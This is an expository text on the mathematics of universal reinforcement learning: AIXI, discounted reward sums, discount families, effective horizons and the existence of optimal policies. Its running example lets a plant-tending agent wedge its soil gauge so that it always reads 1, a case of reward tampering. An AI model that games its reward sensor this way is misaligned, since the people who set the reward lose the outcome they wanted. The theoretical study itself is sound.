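# Utility as a Discounted Sum of Rewards over an Interaction History

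## Agents, environments and histories

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies agents that learn how to act from a numerical signal called the reward. An agent is any system that takes in data and outputs actions, and its environment is whatever receives those actions and supplies the data. In the most general form of the theory, each observation carries a reward and each time step has a weight. The utility of an entire interaction history is the weighted sum of its rewards, and the agent acts to maximize expected utility.

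The formalism dates from 2000, when Hutter combined sequential decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Sequential decision theory gives the best course of action for an agent that already knows the probabilities governing its environment. Solomonoff's theory, which dates from the 1960s, gives forecasts when those probabilities are unknown. Hutter used these forecasts in place of the known probabilities, and so obtained an agent for environments about which it knows almost nothing in advance. He did not claim that the decision-theoretic half was new. He explained his motive most clearly in a later, more accessible account, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003). There he observed that unlimited computing power would make perfect chess trivial but would not produce a machine that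 can drive a car, because nobody has yet stated exactly what the problem of driving is. The definitions below are an attempt to state exactly the problem of acting intelligently in general.

For example, suppose an agent tends a plant. Someone who wanted a healthy plant installed a soil gauge that reads 1 when the soil is moist and 0 when it is dry, and the reading is the agent's reward. At each time step, the agent can water the soil or wedge the gauge so that it reads 1 from then on, however dry the soil becomes.

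### The cycle of action and observation

In step t, the agent outputs an action a_t, the environment returns an observation o_t, and step t+1 begins. Nothing else passes between them. Hutter describes the pair as two Turing machines (idealised computers that read and write symbols on tapes), where each machine's output tape is the other's input tape. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read. Similarly, in the simplest version of the plant-tending example, the agent cannot observe the soil directly and receives only the gauge reading.

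A history is the sequence of actions and observations, a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 and so on. After three steps the agent might have the finite history "water, 0, water, 1, wedge, 1", which is all the information it has when it chooses its fourth action. An infinite history continues forever, and every finite history is the beginning of many infinite ones. Utility, as defined above, is assigned to the complete history. With two actions and two readings, each step has four possible outcomes, so there are more than a million possible histories of ten steps. The set of infinite histories is uncountable, so the theory assigns probabilities to their finite beginnings and works from those.

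Most textbook reinforcement learning avoids histories by assuming that the agent sees a state containing everything relevant to the future, as the position on a chessboard very nearly does. The general theory drops this assumption, called the Markov property. The assumption fails if the gauge reading is taken as the state, because a reading of 0 an hour after watering calls for a different forecast than a reading of 0 after a month without water. Hutter therefore uses the complete history as the state, so no state ever occurs twice. He had in mind large systems whose input is something like a video image, with about 2^16 bits of action and input per step and a lifetime of 2^32 steps. A single step then has 2^65536 possible combinations of action and input, too many for the agent to try each one even once.

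Aslanides's thesis *AIXIJS* (2016) lists several simplifications in this set-up: time runs in discrete steps, the sets of actions and observations are finite, and every action is available at every step. The strongest assumption is that the agent stands outside its environment. Aslanides calls the model dualistic for this reason and grants that a real agent would be part of the world it acts on. In the example, wedging the gauge changes what the agent will observe, but nothing that happens to the plant, the gauge or the room can change the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) relaxes this assumption by examining environments that can read and rewrite the agent's program.

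### Environments and policies

An environment is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, given the history so far and the latest action. The notation ν(o | h a) denotes the probability of observation o after history h and action a. An environment is deterministic if every such probability is 0 or 1. In the gauge example, if h contains a "wedge", the gauge reads 1 with probability 1 at every later step. Otherwise, the probability that it reads 1 depends on how often and how recently the agent watered.

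These probabilities usually come from some underlying process, here the water in the soil. Aslanides's full definition of an environment includes a hidden state, a rule for how actions change that state, and a rule for how the state produces the agent's input. He then works only with the conditional probabilities, since the agent has no access to the rest. The agent cannot distinguish two environments that have the same conditional probabilities, even if their inner workings differ. Moist soil and a stuck gauge can produce the same reading, and the earlier part of the history may be the only way to tell them apart.

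Multiplying the conditional probabilities gives the probability of a whole run of observations. For three steps it is

ν(o_1 | a_1) × ν(o_2 | a_1 o_1 a_2) × ν(o_3 | a_1 o_1 a_2 o_2 a_3).

The environment takes actions as inputs and does not assign them probabilities. An observation at step t cannot depend on actions after step t, and an environment with this property is called chronological.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action for every finite history, including histories that will never occur. "Always water" is a policy for the plant-tending agent, and so is "water until the gauge has read 0 twice in a row, then wedge it". A policy may also randomise, giving each action a probability π(a | h). The probability of any finite history is the product, over its steps, of the policy's probability for the action and the environment's probability for the observation. Kim and Lee (2026), in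 *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the resulting distribution over histories as ν^π, with the policy as a superscript on the environment. The value of a policy is its expected utility under this distribution.

A policy and an environment have almost the same form, since each maps histories to the next symbol. Hutter notes this symmetry and says it breaks because part of the agent's input counts as reward, which the agent has to maximise. He puts the reward in the agent's input because humans will be the environment with which the agent communicates, and they want to dictate what is good and what is wrong, "not the other way round".

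### Three ways to write the reward

Rewards can be frequent or very rare. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describes a chess player that receives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. He also imagines a humanoid robot whose reward combines its battery charge and the condition of its body with praise or punishment from a teacher. Researchers write such rewards in three ways.

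In the most common notation, the agent's input is a pair (o_t, r_t), where r_t is the reward. Aslanides calls this pair a percept and uses "observation" only for o_t, as do Kim and Lee.

The second notation treats the whole input as the observation and computes the reward from it with a function, r(o_t). For the gauge, r(o) = o. Each notation can be converted to the other. A pair can be treated as a single observation, with r returning its second component. In the other direction, o_t can be paired with r(o_t), which adds no information because o_t already determines the reward. Hutter uses both notations at once.

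The third notation gives a number to the history at each step. Aslanides takes it from Laurent Orseau's work of 2011: a per-step utility u(h) replaces the reward, and an ordinary reward-maximising agent reappears if u(h) equals the reward in the latest percept. Hibbard, in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), obtains Hutter's agent by the same substitution. In symbols, for a history h that ends with the observation o_t,

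u(h) = r(o_t).

The three notations describe the same agent only when this equation holds, and the definition of u does not require it to hold. For example, a per-step utility could equal 1 until the agent wedges the gauge and 0 afterwards, so that two histories ending in the same reading can receive different values. The notation is used because it allows such utilities. Ring and Orseau compare the reward-maximising agent with three others, which seek a goal, correct predictions, or knowledge.

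"Utility" has two meanings in this literature. Hutter in 2000 called the reward "credit" and defined utility as the sum of future credits, so utility belongs to a stretch of history. For Aslanides, as for Orseau before him, utility is what the agent gets at one step, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of utilities. If a gauge is stuck at 1, the agent gets a utility of 1 at every step in the per-step usage, but a single utility for the whole stretch in Hutter's. From here on, "utility" without qualification means U, the number assigned to a complete history; u(h) is always called "per-step utility"; and "reward" means r(o), a number read from a single observation and usually between 0 and 1. "Observation" means everything the agent receives in one step, including the reward.

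### Unknown environments and AIXI

The agent does not generally know which environment it is in, so it has a prior, which assigns a positive weight to each environment in a set of candidates. The weights add up to 1. The plant-tending agent might split its weight between environments in which a wedged gauge always reads 1 and environments in which the wedge has no effect. After each observation, the agent updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to add up to 1. If a wedged gauge reads 1 in soil that has gone a month without water, weight moves towards the first group. If the wedged gauge read 0, the first group's weight would fall to zero, and no later observation could restore it.

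The weighted average of all the candidates' predictions gives the probability of the next observation from the history and the latest action, so it is itself an environment. This mixture is usually written ξ. Any definition that works for a known environment can be applied to an unknown one by substituting ξ for the known environment, which keeps the theory compact.

AIXI is the agent that results when the candidates are all computable environments and the prior favours the simple ones. Hutter represents each environment as a program q for a universal computer and gives it the weight 2^(−length of q in bits). A ten-bit program has weight 1/1024, and every further bit halves the weight. Hutter excludes no computable environment in advance, a principle he credits to Epicurus, and gives simpler ones more weight, following Ockham's razor. Random environments need no separate treatment because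 they are mixtures of deterministic ones. The probabilities of the next observation can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. The mixture is then only a "semimeasure", and some authors interpret the missing probability as the chance that the history ends.

The case for this prior rests on a theorem of Solomonoff's about pure prediction. If some computable distribution generates the data, the mixture's expected squared forecast errors, summed over all time steps, stay below a finite bound that grows with the complexity of that distribution. The errors must therefore shrink to zero. Hutter extends this convergence to agents that act, but only along the history the agent experiences, so an AIXI that never wedges the gauge may never learn what wedging it does.

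That gap affects what can be claimed about AIXI. Hutter argues that it is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible, and he proves that it is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in one. Hibbard points out that this is a weak guarantee, since agents that start with knowledge of the Earth do better on Earth, and nobody should want to ride in a car driven by AIXI. Aslanides reports two more serious problems. Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI can permanently settle on an inferior policy because it judges further exploration not worthwhile. Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a badly chosen prior, even one that gives every computable environment a positive weight, can make the agent follow an arbitrary computable policy for as long as that policy's expected reward exceeds some small amount. Hutter had expected the choice of universal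 computer, which determines the program lengths and therefore the prior, to matter only slightly.

AIXI is also incomputable, since no program can carry out the sum over all programs. According to Hutter, one of its approximations learnt noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. In the theory, though, AIXI is mainly used to define what an agent with unlimited computation would do.

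The definitions have changed little since. In 2026, Kim and Lee set out to build an agent that forecasts its own future rewards directly instead of modelling the environment, but they define histories, policies and environments as Hutter did, with finite sets of actions and observations and rewards between 0 and 1. They use the name AIXI more loosely than he did, for the best policy in a mixture over any countable set of environments, with any prior.

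## Adding up weighted rewards over an endless history

Written out, the utility of a complete history is

U = w(1) r(o_1) + w(2) r(o_2) + w(3) r(o_3) + …,

or U = Σ_t w(t) r(o_t) for short. The weights w(t) are non-negative and depend only on the number of the step. Actions do not appear in the formula, so they affect utility only through the observations that follow them.

### Convergence and the weight of the future

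The sum has infinitely many terms and could be infinite. Two conditions prevent this: every reward lies between 0 and 1, and the weights have a finite sum. The proof takes two lines. For every n,

0 ≤ w(1) r(o_1) + … + w(n) r(o_n) ≤ w(1) + … + w(n) ≤ Σ_t w(t).

The partial sums on the left never decrease and never exceed the fixed number on the right, so they converge.

A similar argument limits the influence of the distant future. Let Γ(t) stand for the weight of step t and all later steps together. If two histories agree for the first n steps, those steps cancel when one utility is subtracted from the other. At each later step the rewards differ by at most 1, so

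|U − U′| ≤ w(n+1) + w(n+2) + … = Γ(n+1).

The difference equals this bound if one history has a reward of 1 at every later step and the other has 0. Since the weights have a finite sum, Γ(n+1) shrinks to zero as n grows, so a long enough beginning determines the utility of an endless history to any desired accuracy. The existence of a best policy depends on this property.

For example, let w(t) = 2^(−t), so that the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the soil gauge reads 1, 0, 1, 0, … for ever, the utility is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3. If it reads 0, 1, 0, 1, …, the utility is 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + … = 1/3. The second history is the first one delayed by a single step, and the delay halves its utility. After ten steps the remaining weights add up to 1/1024, so later readings can change the utility by at most about 0.001. The weights fall so steeply that a 1 followed by zeros for ever has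 the same utility, 1/2, as a 0 followed by ones for ever.

The weights in this example already add up to 1. Dividing any other summable weights by their total makes them do the same. This normalisation leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it multiplies every expected utility by the same factor. It also turns U into a weighted average of the rewards, which lies between 0 and 1 when the rewards do. For rewards between a and b, *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) replaces each r by (r − a)/(b − a), and the normalised utility changes in the same way. The chess player's rewards of −1, 0 and 1 become 0, 1/2 and 1.

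An agent partway through its history can normalise again. It can no longer change its past rewards, so only the rest of the sum matters to its choice. Dividing that rest by the remaining weight gives the discounted average from step t onwards:

V(t) = [w(t) r(o_t) + w(t+1) r(o_(t+1)) + …] / Γ(t).

The division puts the prospects at step 10 and at step 10,000 on the same scale. Without it, an agent late in its history would assign almost no value to the future, however good the rewards, because little weight remains.

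The notation varies between works. In 2003 Hutter summed rewards over a lifetime of m steps without weights, which is the formula above with w(t) = 1 up to step m and 0 afterwards. Kim and Lee give the reward k steps ahead a weight of γ^k and multiply the sum by 1 − γ to normalise it. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, propose a version of AIXI that can model worlds containing other agents like itself. Their conference slides introduce this agent by analogy with a predictor, without writing out a sum of rewards or any weights. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), a later work on such agents, gives the weights explicitly and uses Γ_t for the sum of the discounts γ_k from step t onwards.

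### Effective horizons

The remaining weight also gives a measure of how far ahead an agent looks. Choose a small share ε. The effective horizon at step t is the smallest number of steps h for which

Γ(t+h) ≤ ε Γ(t).

In words, the next h steps hold all but a share ε of the remaining weight. Hutter sets ε to 1/2, while Kim and Lee don't fix its value. They point out that, with geometric weights, cutting off the normalised sum at the horizon changes it by at most ε. This also holds for any summable weights.

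Planning only up to the horizon is therefore nearly as good as planning forever. Suppose a policy does at least as well as every other policy when only the rewards up to the horizon count. Including the later rewards cannot lower its score and can raise another policy's score by at most ε, so it falls short of any other policy by at most ε. An agent with a short effective horizon gains almost nothing by planning further ahead, even if the environment offers enormous benefits later.

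The horizon depends on the family of weights. The table uses Hutter's share of 1/2, and ~ marks an approximation for large t.

| Family | w(t) | Remaining weight Γ(t) | Steps holding half the remaining weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lifetime m | 1 up to step m, then 0 | m − t + 1 | (m − t + 1)/2 |
| Geometric | γ^t, with γ below 1 | γ^t/(1 − γ) | ln 2 / ln(1/γ) |
| Quadratic | 1/(t(t+1)) | 1/t | t |
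| Power | t^(−1−δ), with δ above 0 | ~ t^(−δ)/δ | ~ (2^(1/δ) − 1) t |
| Near-harmonic | 1/(t ln² t) | ~ 1/ln t | ~ t² |
| Universal | 2^(−K(t)) | no computable formula | grows faster than every computable function |

A fixed lifetime suits an agent whose last step is known in advance. All steps count equally until then, and the horizon shrinks as the end approaches. Hutter objects that the lifetime is usually unknown, since people decide how long to run a system partly based on the quality of its output.

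Geometric weights are the standard choice. Each step's weight is a fixed fraction γ of the previous step's weight, so the horizon stays the same as the agent ages. With γ = 0.99, half of the remaining weight lies in the next 69 steps and 95% in the next 299. With γ = 0.95, the figures are 14 and 59 steps, and Hutter remarks that such an agent will not plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

Hutter sees a fixed horizon as a defect, because for every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one. Five steps are enough for noughts and crosses but too few for chess. The defect also affects learning. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between slot-machine arms whose average payouts it does not know. Hutter cites results from the 1980s showing that, for every γ below 1, the policy with the highest expected discounted reward can settle permanently on an inferior arm. Trying the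 other arms means giving up reward now, and the later benefit of finding a better one is discounted too heavily to make up for it.

Quadratic weights give a horizon that grows with age. The weight at step t, 1/(t(t+1)), equals 1/t − 1/(t+1), so in the sum from step t onwards every term cancels except the first, 1/t. The weights from step 1 therefore sum to 1 and need no further normalisation. The remaining weight halves between step t and step 2t, so an agent at step 100 has half of its remaining weight in the next 100 steps, and it has 95% in the next 1,900. Hutter finds this appealing because people aged k years seem to plan for no more than perhaps the next k years. Unlike a geometric agent, an agent with quadratic weights learns to play the best arm in bandit problems, because its horizon eventually exceeds any length of time that exploration needs to increase reward.

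Lower powers give the agent a longer horizon. With δ = 0.1, the first half of the remaining weight covers about 1,023 times the agent's age. With near-harmonic weights (which start at step 2, since ln 1 = 0), it covers roughly the square of the age. The weights cannot decay as slowly as the harmonic weights 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, because those have an infinite sum.

Hutter's universal weights give the reward at step t a weight of 2^(−K(t)), where K(t) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints t. No program is the beginning of another, so the weights sum to at most 1. For most t the weight is at most 1/t, and it never falls below a constant multiple of 1/(t log² t), so it resembles the near-harmonic family. Unlike that family, it favors steps whose numbers have short programs. The number 2^1000 has one, so the reward at that step counts for far more than the reward at a typical step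 just before it.

This irregularity explains the extreme horizon. Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. Adding a fixed number of bits to a program that prints t turns it into one that prints f(t). The weight of step f(t) is therefore at least a fixed fraction of the weight of step t, and the fraction depends on f but not on t. As a result, no computable function can give the point after which future rewards stop mattering. The drawback is that K is incomputable, so no program can calculate the weights exactly, although one can approximate them from below. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) examines agents with a fixed lifetime and no discounting, and agents with general discounting, where the weights can be any that a program can approximate from below. The universal weights belong to the second case.

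### Equal weights for ever

If every step in an endless history has the same weight, the weights have an infinite sum. The total reward is then infinite whether the gauge reads 1 at every step, alternates between 1 and 0, or reads 1 only once in every million steps. An agent that compares totals therefore has no reason to prefer moist soil at every step to moist soil once in every million.

Finding the best behaviour for a fixed lifetime m and then letting m grow can fail to solve the problem. Hutter gives the example of an agent that can earn l days of holiday by first working for √l days in a row. A working day has reward 0 and a day of earned holiday has reward 1. The best plan is to work for 10 days and rest for 100 if the lifetime is 110 days, and to work for 100 days and rest for 10,000 if it is 10,100 days. Both plans beat a routine of two days' work and four days' holiday, which yields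 a reward on only two thirds of the days. As the lifetime grows, the holiday starts later and later under the best plan. In the limit the agent works for ever and its total reward is 0, the worst possible result. Summable positive weights avoid this outcome, because working for ever has a utility of 0 and any plan that eventually includes a holiday has a positive utility.

### Average reward

The main alternative to discounting is the long-run average, where the agent maximises the limit of A(m), the average of the first m rewards, as m grows. The average is 1 for a gauge that always reads 1 and 1/2 for a gauge that alternates, so it separates the two histories that equal weights could not. It also requires no choice of discount factor. But the limit does not always exist, even with bounded rewards. Hutter gives the example of a 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, with each run twice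 as long as the last. The average never settles, because it falls to 1/3 at the end of every run of zeros and rises to about 2/3 at the end of every later run of ones.

Hutter's 2006 paper compares the limit of the average A(m) with the limit of V(t), the discounted average from step t onwards, as t grows. His main theorem is that the two limits are equal if both exist and the weights never increase from one step to the next. This holds for every bounded sequence of rewards, without assuming that the environment is Markov or that the agent can undo its mistakes. He proves it for deterministic environments and states that the main theorems extend to probabilistic ones.

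The two limits need not both exist. With geometric weights and alternating rewards, the average tends to 1/2 while V(t) keeps switching between 1/(1+γ) and γ/(1+γ). If γ = 1/2, these are the 2/3 and 1/3 of the earlier example. The swings are wider if the rewards come in runs of length 1, 2, 3, 4, ..., alternately ones and zeros. The average again tends to 1/2, but a geometric agent has a fixed horizon, and the runs eventually become much longer than that horizon. Its discounted average is then near 1 at the start of a run of ones and near 0 at the start of a run of zeros. With quadratic weights, the horizon covers more and more runs as the agent ages, so V(t) tends to 1/2.

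Whether one limit guarantees the other depends on how fast the horizon grows. If it grows at least in proportion to the agent's age, the discounted limit exists whenever the limiting average does. The converse holds if the horizon grows at most in proportion to age. The exact conditions concern Γ(t)/w(t), which is closely related to the effective horizon. Power weights, including quadratic ones, satisfy both conditions, so each limit exists exactly when the other does. Near-harmonic weights satisfy only the first condition. For example, when they are applied to the doubling runs described above, V(t) converges to 1/2 although the average never converges. Hutter also proves that neither condition can be relaxed for weights that never increase.

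The theorem does not cover weights that sometimes increase. For example, if only even steps have weight, and the reward is 1 at odd steps and 0 at even steps, the discounted average is always 0 while the plain average is 1/2. The theorem also does not cover universal weights, which increase at some steps, such as those with round numbers.

The two objectives differ even where the limits agree. The theorem concerns the prospects of an agent that has already acted for a very long time, whereas U also counts the early steps. For example, the sequences 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, … have the same average, but under the weights 2^(−t) the first has twice the utility of the second.

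A deeper problem is that the average does not depend on any finite stretch of the history. Changing the first million rewards does not change the limit. Hutter illustrates this with an agent that follows an arbitrary policy for the first k steps and an optimal one from then on. In environments where each step is an independent repetition of the same situation, its average is as high as if it had acted optimally from the start, however large k is. Anyone who runs an agent sees only a finite part of its history, so the average alone guarantees nothing about what they will see. Even infinitely many rewards can leave the average unchanged. A gauge that reads 1 only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on has an average of 0, the same as a gauge that never reads 1.

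One could break ties between policies with equal averages by adding up how far their rewards are above or below the average. Hutter notes that this "differential gain" is well defined in Markov environments where the agent keeps returning to the same set of states. In more general environments the running total may oscillate and, like the original sum, fail to converge.

### Reasons for discounting and the choice of weights

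Convergence is the mathematical reason for discounting, and it requires only that the weights have a finite sum, as they do in every family in the table. It is therefore a reason to discount, but it doesn't determine how steeply.

Another reason is a preference for rewards that come sooner. A plain sum over a fixed lifetime is the same whether the rewards arrive early or late. Hutter argues that people usually do not want good output delayed for a slight increase in reward, particularly if they have not decided how long to run the agent. This supports weights that fall with time. How fast they fall depends on how impatient the people are, which cannot be derived from the theory.

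The risk that the history will end leads to more definite weights. Suppose an agent survives each step with probability γ and receives no reward after it stops. Its expected total reward is then a geometrically discounted sum, even though late rewards count as much as early ones. Any positive weights that never increase can be interpreted this way. If w(t)/w(1) is the probability that the agent is still running at step t, the expected unweighted total equals U/w(1), so maximising one maximises the other. Geometric weights correspond to a constant risk of stopping. Under quadratic weights, the chance of stopping after step t is 2/(t+2), which is two thirds at the first step and about 2% at step 100. Universal weights can't be interpreted this way because they sometimes increase, and a survival probability cannot.

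This justification applies only to a risk that the agent cannot influence. The weights are the same whatever the agent does, so if some actions are more dangerous than others, the environment's probabilities should account for the difference. When the risk is known and constant, the weights reflect the agent's circumstances, so they give an agent in safer circumstances no reason to discount at the same rate.

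These considerations don't settle on one set of weights, and the choice of weights can decide what the agent does, even with the same reward function and the same knowledge of its environment. Suppose the plant-tending agent can dig a channel. Digging takes ten steps, during which the gauge reads 0, and the soil stays moist from then on. The agent's existing routine yields 1, 0, 1, 0, …. With γ = 0.9, digging has a normalised utility of 0.35 and the routine has 0.53, so the agent never digs. With γ = 0.99, the figures are 0.90 and 0.50, so it digs at once. Under quadratic weights, the decision depends on when the agent is first offered the choice. At step 1, digging has a utility of 0.09 and the routine has 0.69, so the agent keeps to the routine. At step 100, the figures are 0.91 and about 0.50, so it digs.

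In 2003 Hutter presented AIXI as a theory without adjustable parameters, yet he called the choice of horizon its "only significant arbitrariness". Geometric weights replace an arbitrary lifetime with an arbitrary time scale, 1/(1 − γ), and letting γ approach 1 brings back the problems of an infinite lifetime. Power weights need no fixed time scale, and he thought they might serve every practical purpose. In theory, though, he was uncomfortable with limiting the horizon to some multiple of the agent's age from the start, and the choice of multiple would itself need a justification.

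He therefore favoured the universal weights, arguing that a designer who starts with the most farsighted weights can still make the agent more short-sighted by shrinking later rewards. The reverse is harder, since rewards that cannot exceed 1 cannot make up for weights that fall too quickly. This choice is also partly a convention because the weights, like AIXI's prior, depend on the choice of universal computer, and a different computer can change each weight by up to a constant factor. By 2006 Hutter was advocating quadratic weights, arguing that they require no artificial time scale and lie exactly on the boundary where the discounted limit exists if and only if the average limit does.

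In 2003 Hutter could not tell how much the choice mattered. It might be a marginal issue, provided that the horizon was very long and had a simple description, such as 2^(2^16) steps, or it might become a central problem for planning in any AI system.

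## From the utility of a history to the best action

Weights and rewards determine the utility of every complete history, but an agent chooses only the actions in it, one at a time, and the environment supplies the observations in between. To find the best action, the agent has to compare the expected utilities of policies that begin with different actions.

### The value recursion

The value of a policy is its expected utility. At step t, after a history h, only the rewards still to come matter to the choice. Let V^π(h) stand for their expected weighted sum when the agent follows the policy π in the environment ν, without dividing by the remaining weight Γ(t). The sum consists of the reward at step t and everything after it, so averaging over the next observation gives

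V^π(h) = Σ_o ν(o | h a) [w(t) r(o) + V^π(h a o)], with a = π(h).

Now let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy can achieve after h. A policy specifies an action for each history separately, so its plans for a reading of 1 place no restriction on its plans for a reading of 0. The agent can therefore continue in the best possible way after every observation, and it has only the current action left to choose:

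V*(h) = max_a Σ_o ν(o | h a) [w(t) r(o) + V*(h a o)].

Substituting the formula into itself gives a maximum over the action at step t, an average over the observation at step t, a maximum over the action at step t+1, and so on. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter describe this "expectimax" calculation as the natural adaptation of minimax search, the standard method for games such as chess. Expectimax averages over the environment's possible replies instead of assuming the most damaging one, as minimax does with an opponent.

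With a fixed lifetime, the agent can find the best action by working backwards from the last step. This takes far less computation than evaluating every policy. With two actions and two readings, a deterministic policy for ten steps makes one decision for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible sequences of readings, so there are 2^1023 such policies. Working backwards requires visiting only about a million histories. An endless history has no last step, but the agent can stop the calculation after step n and count all later rewards as zero. By the tail bound, the error is at most Γ(n+1), which goes to zero as n grows.

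For example, suppose the soil gauge can give any reading from 0 to 1 and the agent has two steps. Watering by hand always gives a reading of 0.6. Opening an irrigation valve gives 1 if the pipe is clear and 0 if it is blocked, and the agent considers the two environments equally likely. Each step has a weight of 1/2.

The calculation starts with the second step. If the agent opened the valve and read 1, it knows that the pipe is clear, so it opens the valve again and adds 0.5 to its utility. If it read 0, it waters by hand and adds 0.3. If it watered by hand at the first step, it has learnt nothing about the pipe. The valve still has an expected reading of only 0.5, so it waters by hand again and adds 0.3. The values of the two first actions are therefore

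- valve: 1/2 × (0.5 + 0.5) + 1/2 × (0 + 0.3) = 0.65
- by hand: 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.60

The agent tries the valve, although its expected reading at the first step is lower. The recursion needs no separate bonus for curiosity. It already includes the benefit of information, because the second maximum comes after the first observation and can depend on it. An agent that had to commit to both actions in advance could get at most 0.60, and an agent that knew the state of the pipe from the start would expect 0.80.

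With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the valve is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56 and watering by hand is still worth 0.60, so the agent never opens the valve or learns whether the pipe is clear. Trying the valve lowers expected reward by 0.1 at the first step and raises it by 0.2 at the second, so it is the better action exactly when the second weight is more than half of the first.

### When a best policy exists

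At each step the recursion takes a maximum over finitely many actions, which always exists. But a policy for an endless history involves infinitely many choices, and there could be ever better policies with no best one. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, show that this cannot happen if the utility function is continuous. Continuity here means that, among all histories that share their first n steps with a given history, the gap between the highest and the lowest utility shrinks to zero as n grows. For a sum of rewards between 0 and 1 with summable weights, the gap is at most Γ(n+1), so every such sum is continuous.

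For reward sums, the proof starts with a sequence of deterministic policies whose values approach the least upper bound on what any policy can achieve. Deterministic policies are enough because randomising only averages their values. Since there are finitely many actions, infinitely many policies in the sequence have the same first action. Since there are also finitely many observations, infinitely many of those agree on what to do after each possible first observation. Repeating this for every step defines a new policy, which agrees over any given number of steps with policies arbitrarily far along the sequence. Two policies that agree for n steps lead to the same probabilities for all events in those steps, so their values differ by at most Γ(n+1). The new policy therefore reaches the upper bound.

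The argument relies on both sets being finite, which Leike (2016) assumes for this purpose in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*. If the agent had infinitely many actions and action k gave a reward of 1 − 1/k, there would be no best action even in a single step.

Wyeth and Hutter also give an example without discounting in which no best policy exists. At each step, the agent can either wait or claim a reward. The first claim gives a reward of 1 − 1/t, where t is the step at which the agent makes it, and all other rewards are 0. The agent gets 0.5 for claiming at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Delaying the first claim by one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that never claims gets 0.

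The recursion fails here. At every step, the least upper bound on the utility the agent can still get by waiting is 1, while claiming yields less than 1. An agent that always takes the action with the higher bound therefore waits forever and gets a utility of 0, the worst possible result. The utility function is discontinuous, because histories that match endless waiting for a million steps can still have utilities of almost 1.

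Discounting removes the problem. With weights of 0.99^t, claiming at step t is worth 0.99^t × (1 − 1/t), which reaches its maximum of about 0.81 at both step 10 and step 11, so the agent can choose either. Even without discounting, an agent that accepts falling 0.01 short of the upper bound can claim at step 100. When the values have a finite bound, there are always policies within any chosen distance of the upper bound, so the example rules out only an exactly optimal policy.

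### Unbounded utility

Every policy in the waiting example has a well-defined value, but if utility has no upper limit, a policy's expected utility can be undefined. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, this happens to every policy of an agent like AIXI.

His agent gives a positive probability to every computable environment. These probabilities must not shrink too fast, which means that some program must be able to take the description of any computable environment and return a positive lower bound on the environment's probability. A prior that halves the weight for every additional bit of program satisfies this condition. The utility function depends only on the sequence of observations and is "computably unbounded", which means that some program can read the beginning of a sequence and sometimes compute a minimum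 utility that holds for every continuation, with no limit on how high these minimums can be. Every computable utility function without an upper limit has this property.

For example, let the utility be the number of times the gauge reads 1 before its first 0, or zero if it never reads 0. A history that begins with a million 1s and then a 0 has a utility of a million, whatever follows. In another environment, the gauge reads 1 for exactly 2^(2^100) steps and then reads 0. A short program produces these readings, so the prior gives this environment a weight far greater than 1 divided by its utility. Its contribution to the expected utility, which is its weight times its utility, is therefore enormous, and there are infinitely many environments like it.

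de Blanc's proof makes this precise. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs outputs. No computable function stays above B, because B grows by drawing on every program that halts. For each j, he constructs an environment that reproduces all the observations so far, then ignores the agent's actions and delivers a sequence with a utility of at least B(j). The probabilities of these environments have a computable lower limit, so the utilities outgrow them infinitely often. Infinitely many terms of the expectation are therefore at least 1, and their sum cannot converge.

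Every policy then has an expected utility that is infinite or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded below but not above, the expectation is minus infinity or undefined, and if utility is unbounded in both directions, the expectation is always undefined. In each case the agent cannot use expected utility to choose between policies. More experience does not help as long as utility remains unbounded over the continuations of what the agent has seen. In the gauge example, the problem disappears only once the gauge has read 0.

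de Blanc considers several ways out. The agent could use a smaller set of hypotheses, which would mean giving up the generality that motivated AIXI. It could have an uncomputable utility function: if the utility of a sequence is the length of the shortest program that produces it, utility is unbounded but its expectation is finite. Its utility could depend on something other than observations, in which case the theorem would not apply, although the expectation might still diverge. The simplest remedy, he suggests, is a bounded utility function.

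The weighted sum of rewards meets this condition, but summable weights alone would not ensure it, since a reward of 2^t with a weight of 2^(−t) contributes 1 at every step. If utility is bounded and regular enough to have an expectation, every policy has a value, but the waiting example shows that there may still be no best policy. Continuity is a stronger condition than boundedness, because with finitely many actions and observations every continuous utility function is also bounded.

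### Histories that may end

So far, the probabilities of the next observation have added up to 1. In AIXI's mixture they can fall short, and nobody can remove the programs responsible in advance, since no algorithm can identify every program that stops producing output. The missing probability after a history h and an action a is the semimeasure loss,

L(h a) = 1 − Σ_o ν(o | h a).

In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the loss as the probability that the agent dies at that step. A policy chooses an action only after a history that ends in an observation, so if no observation arrives, the agent can never act again. The interpretation is general because every sequence of death probabilities corresponds to some semimeasure.

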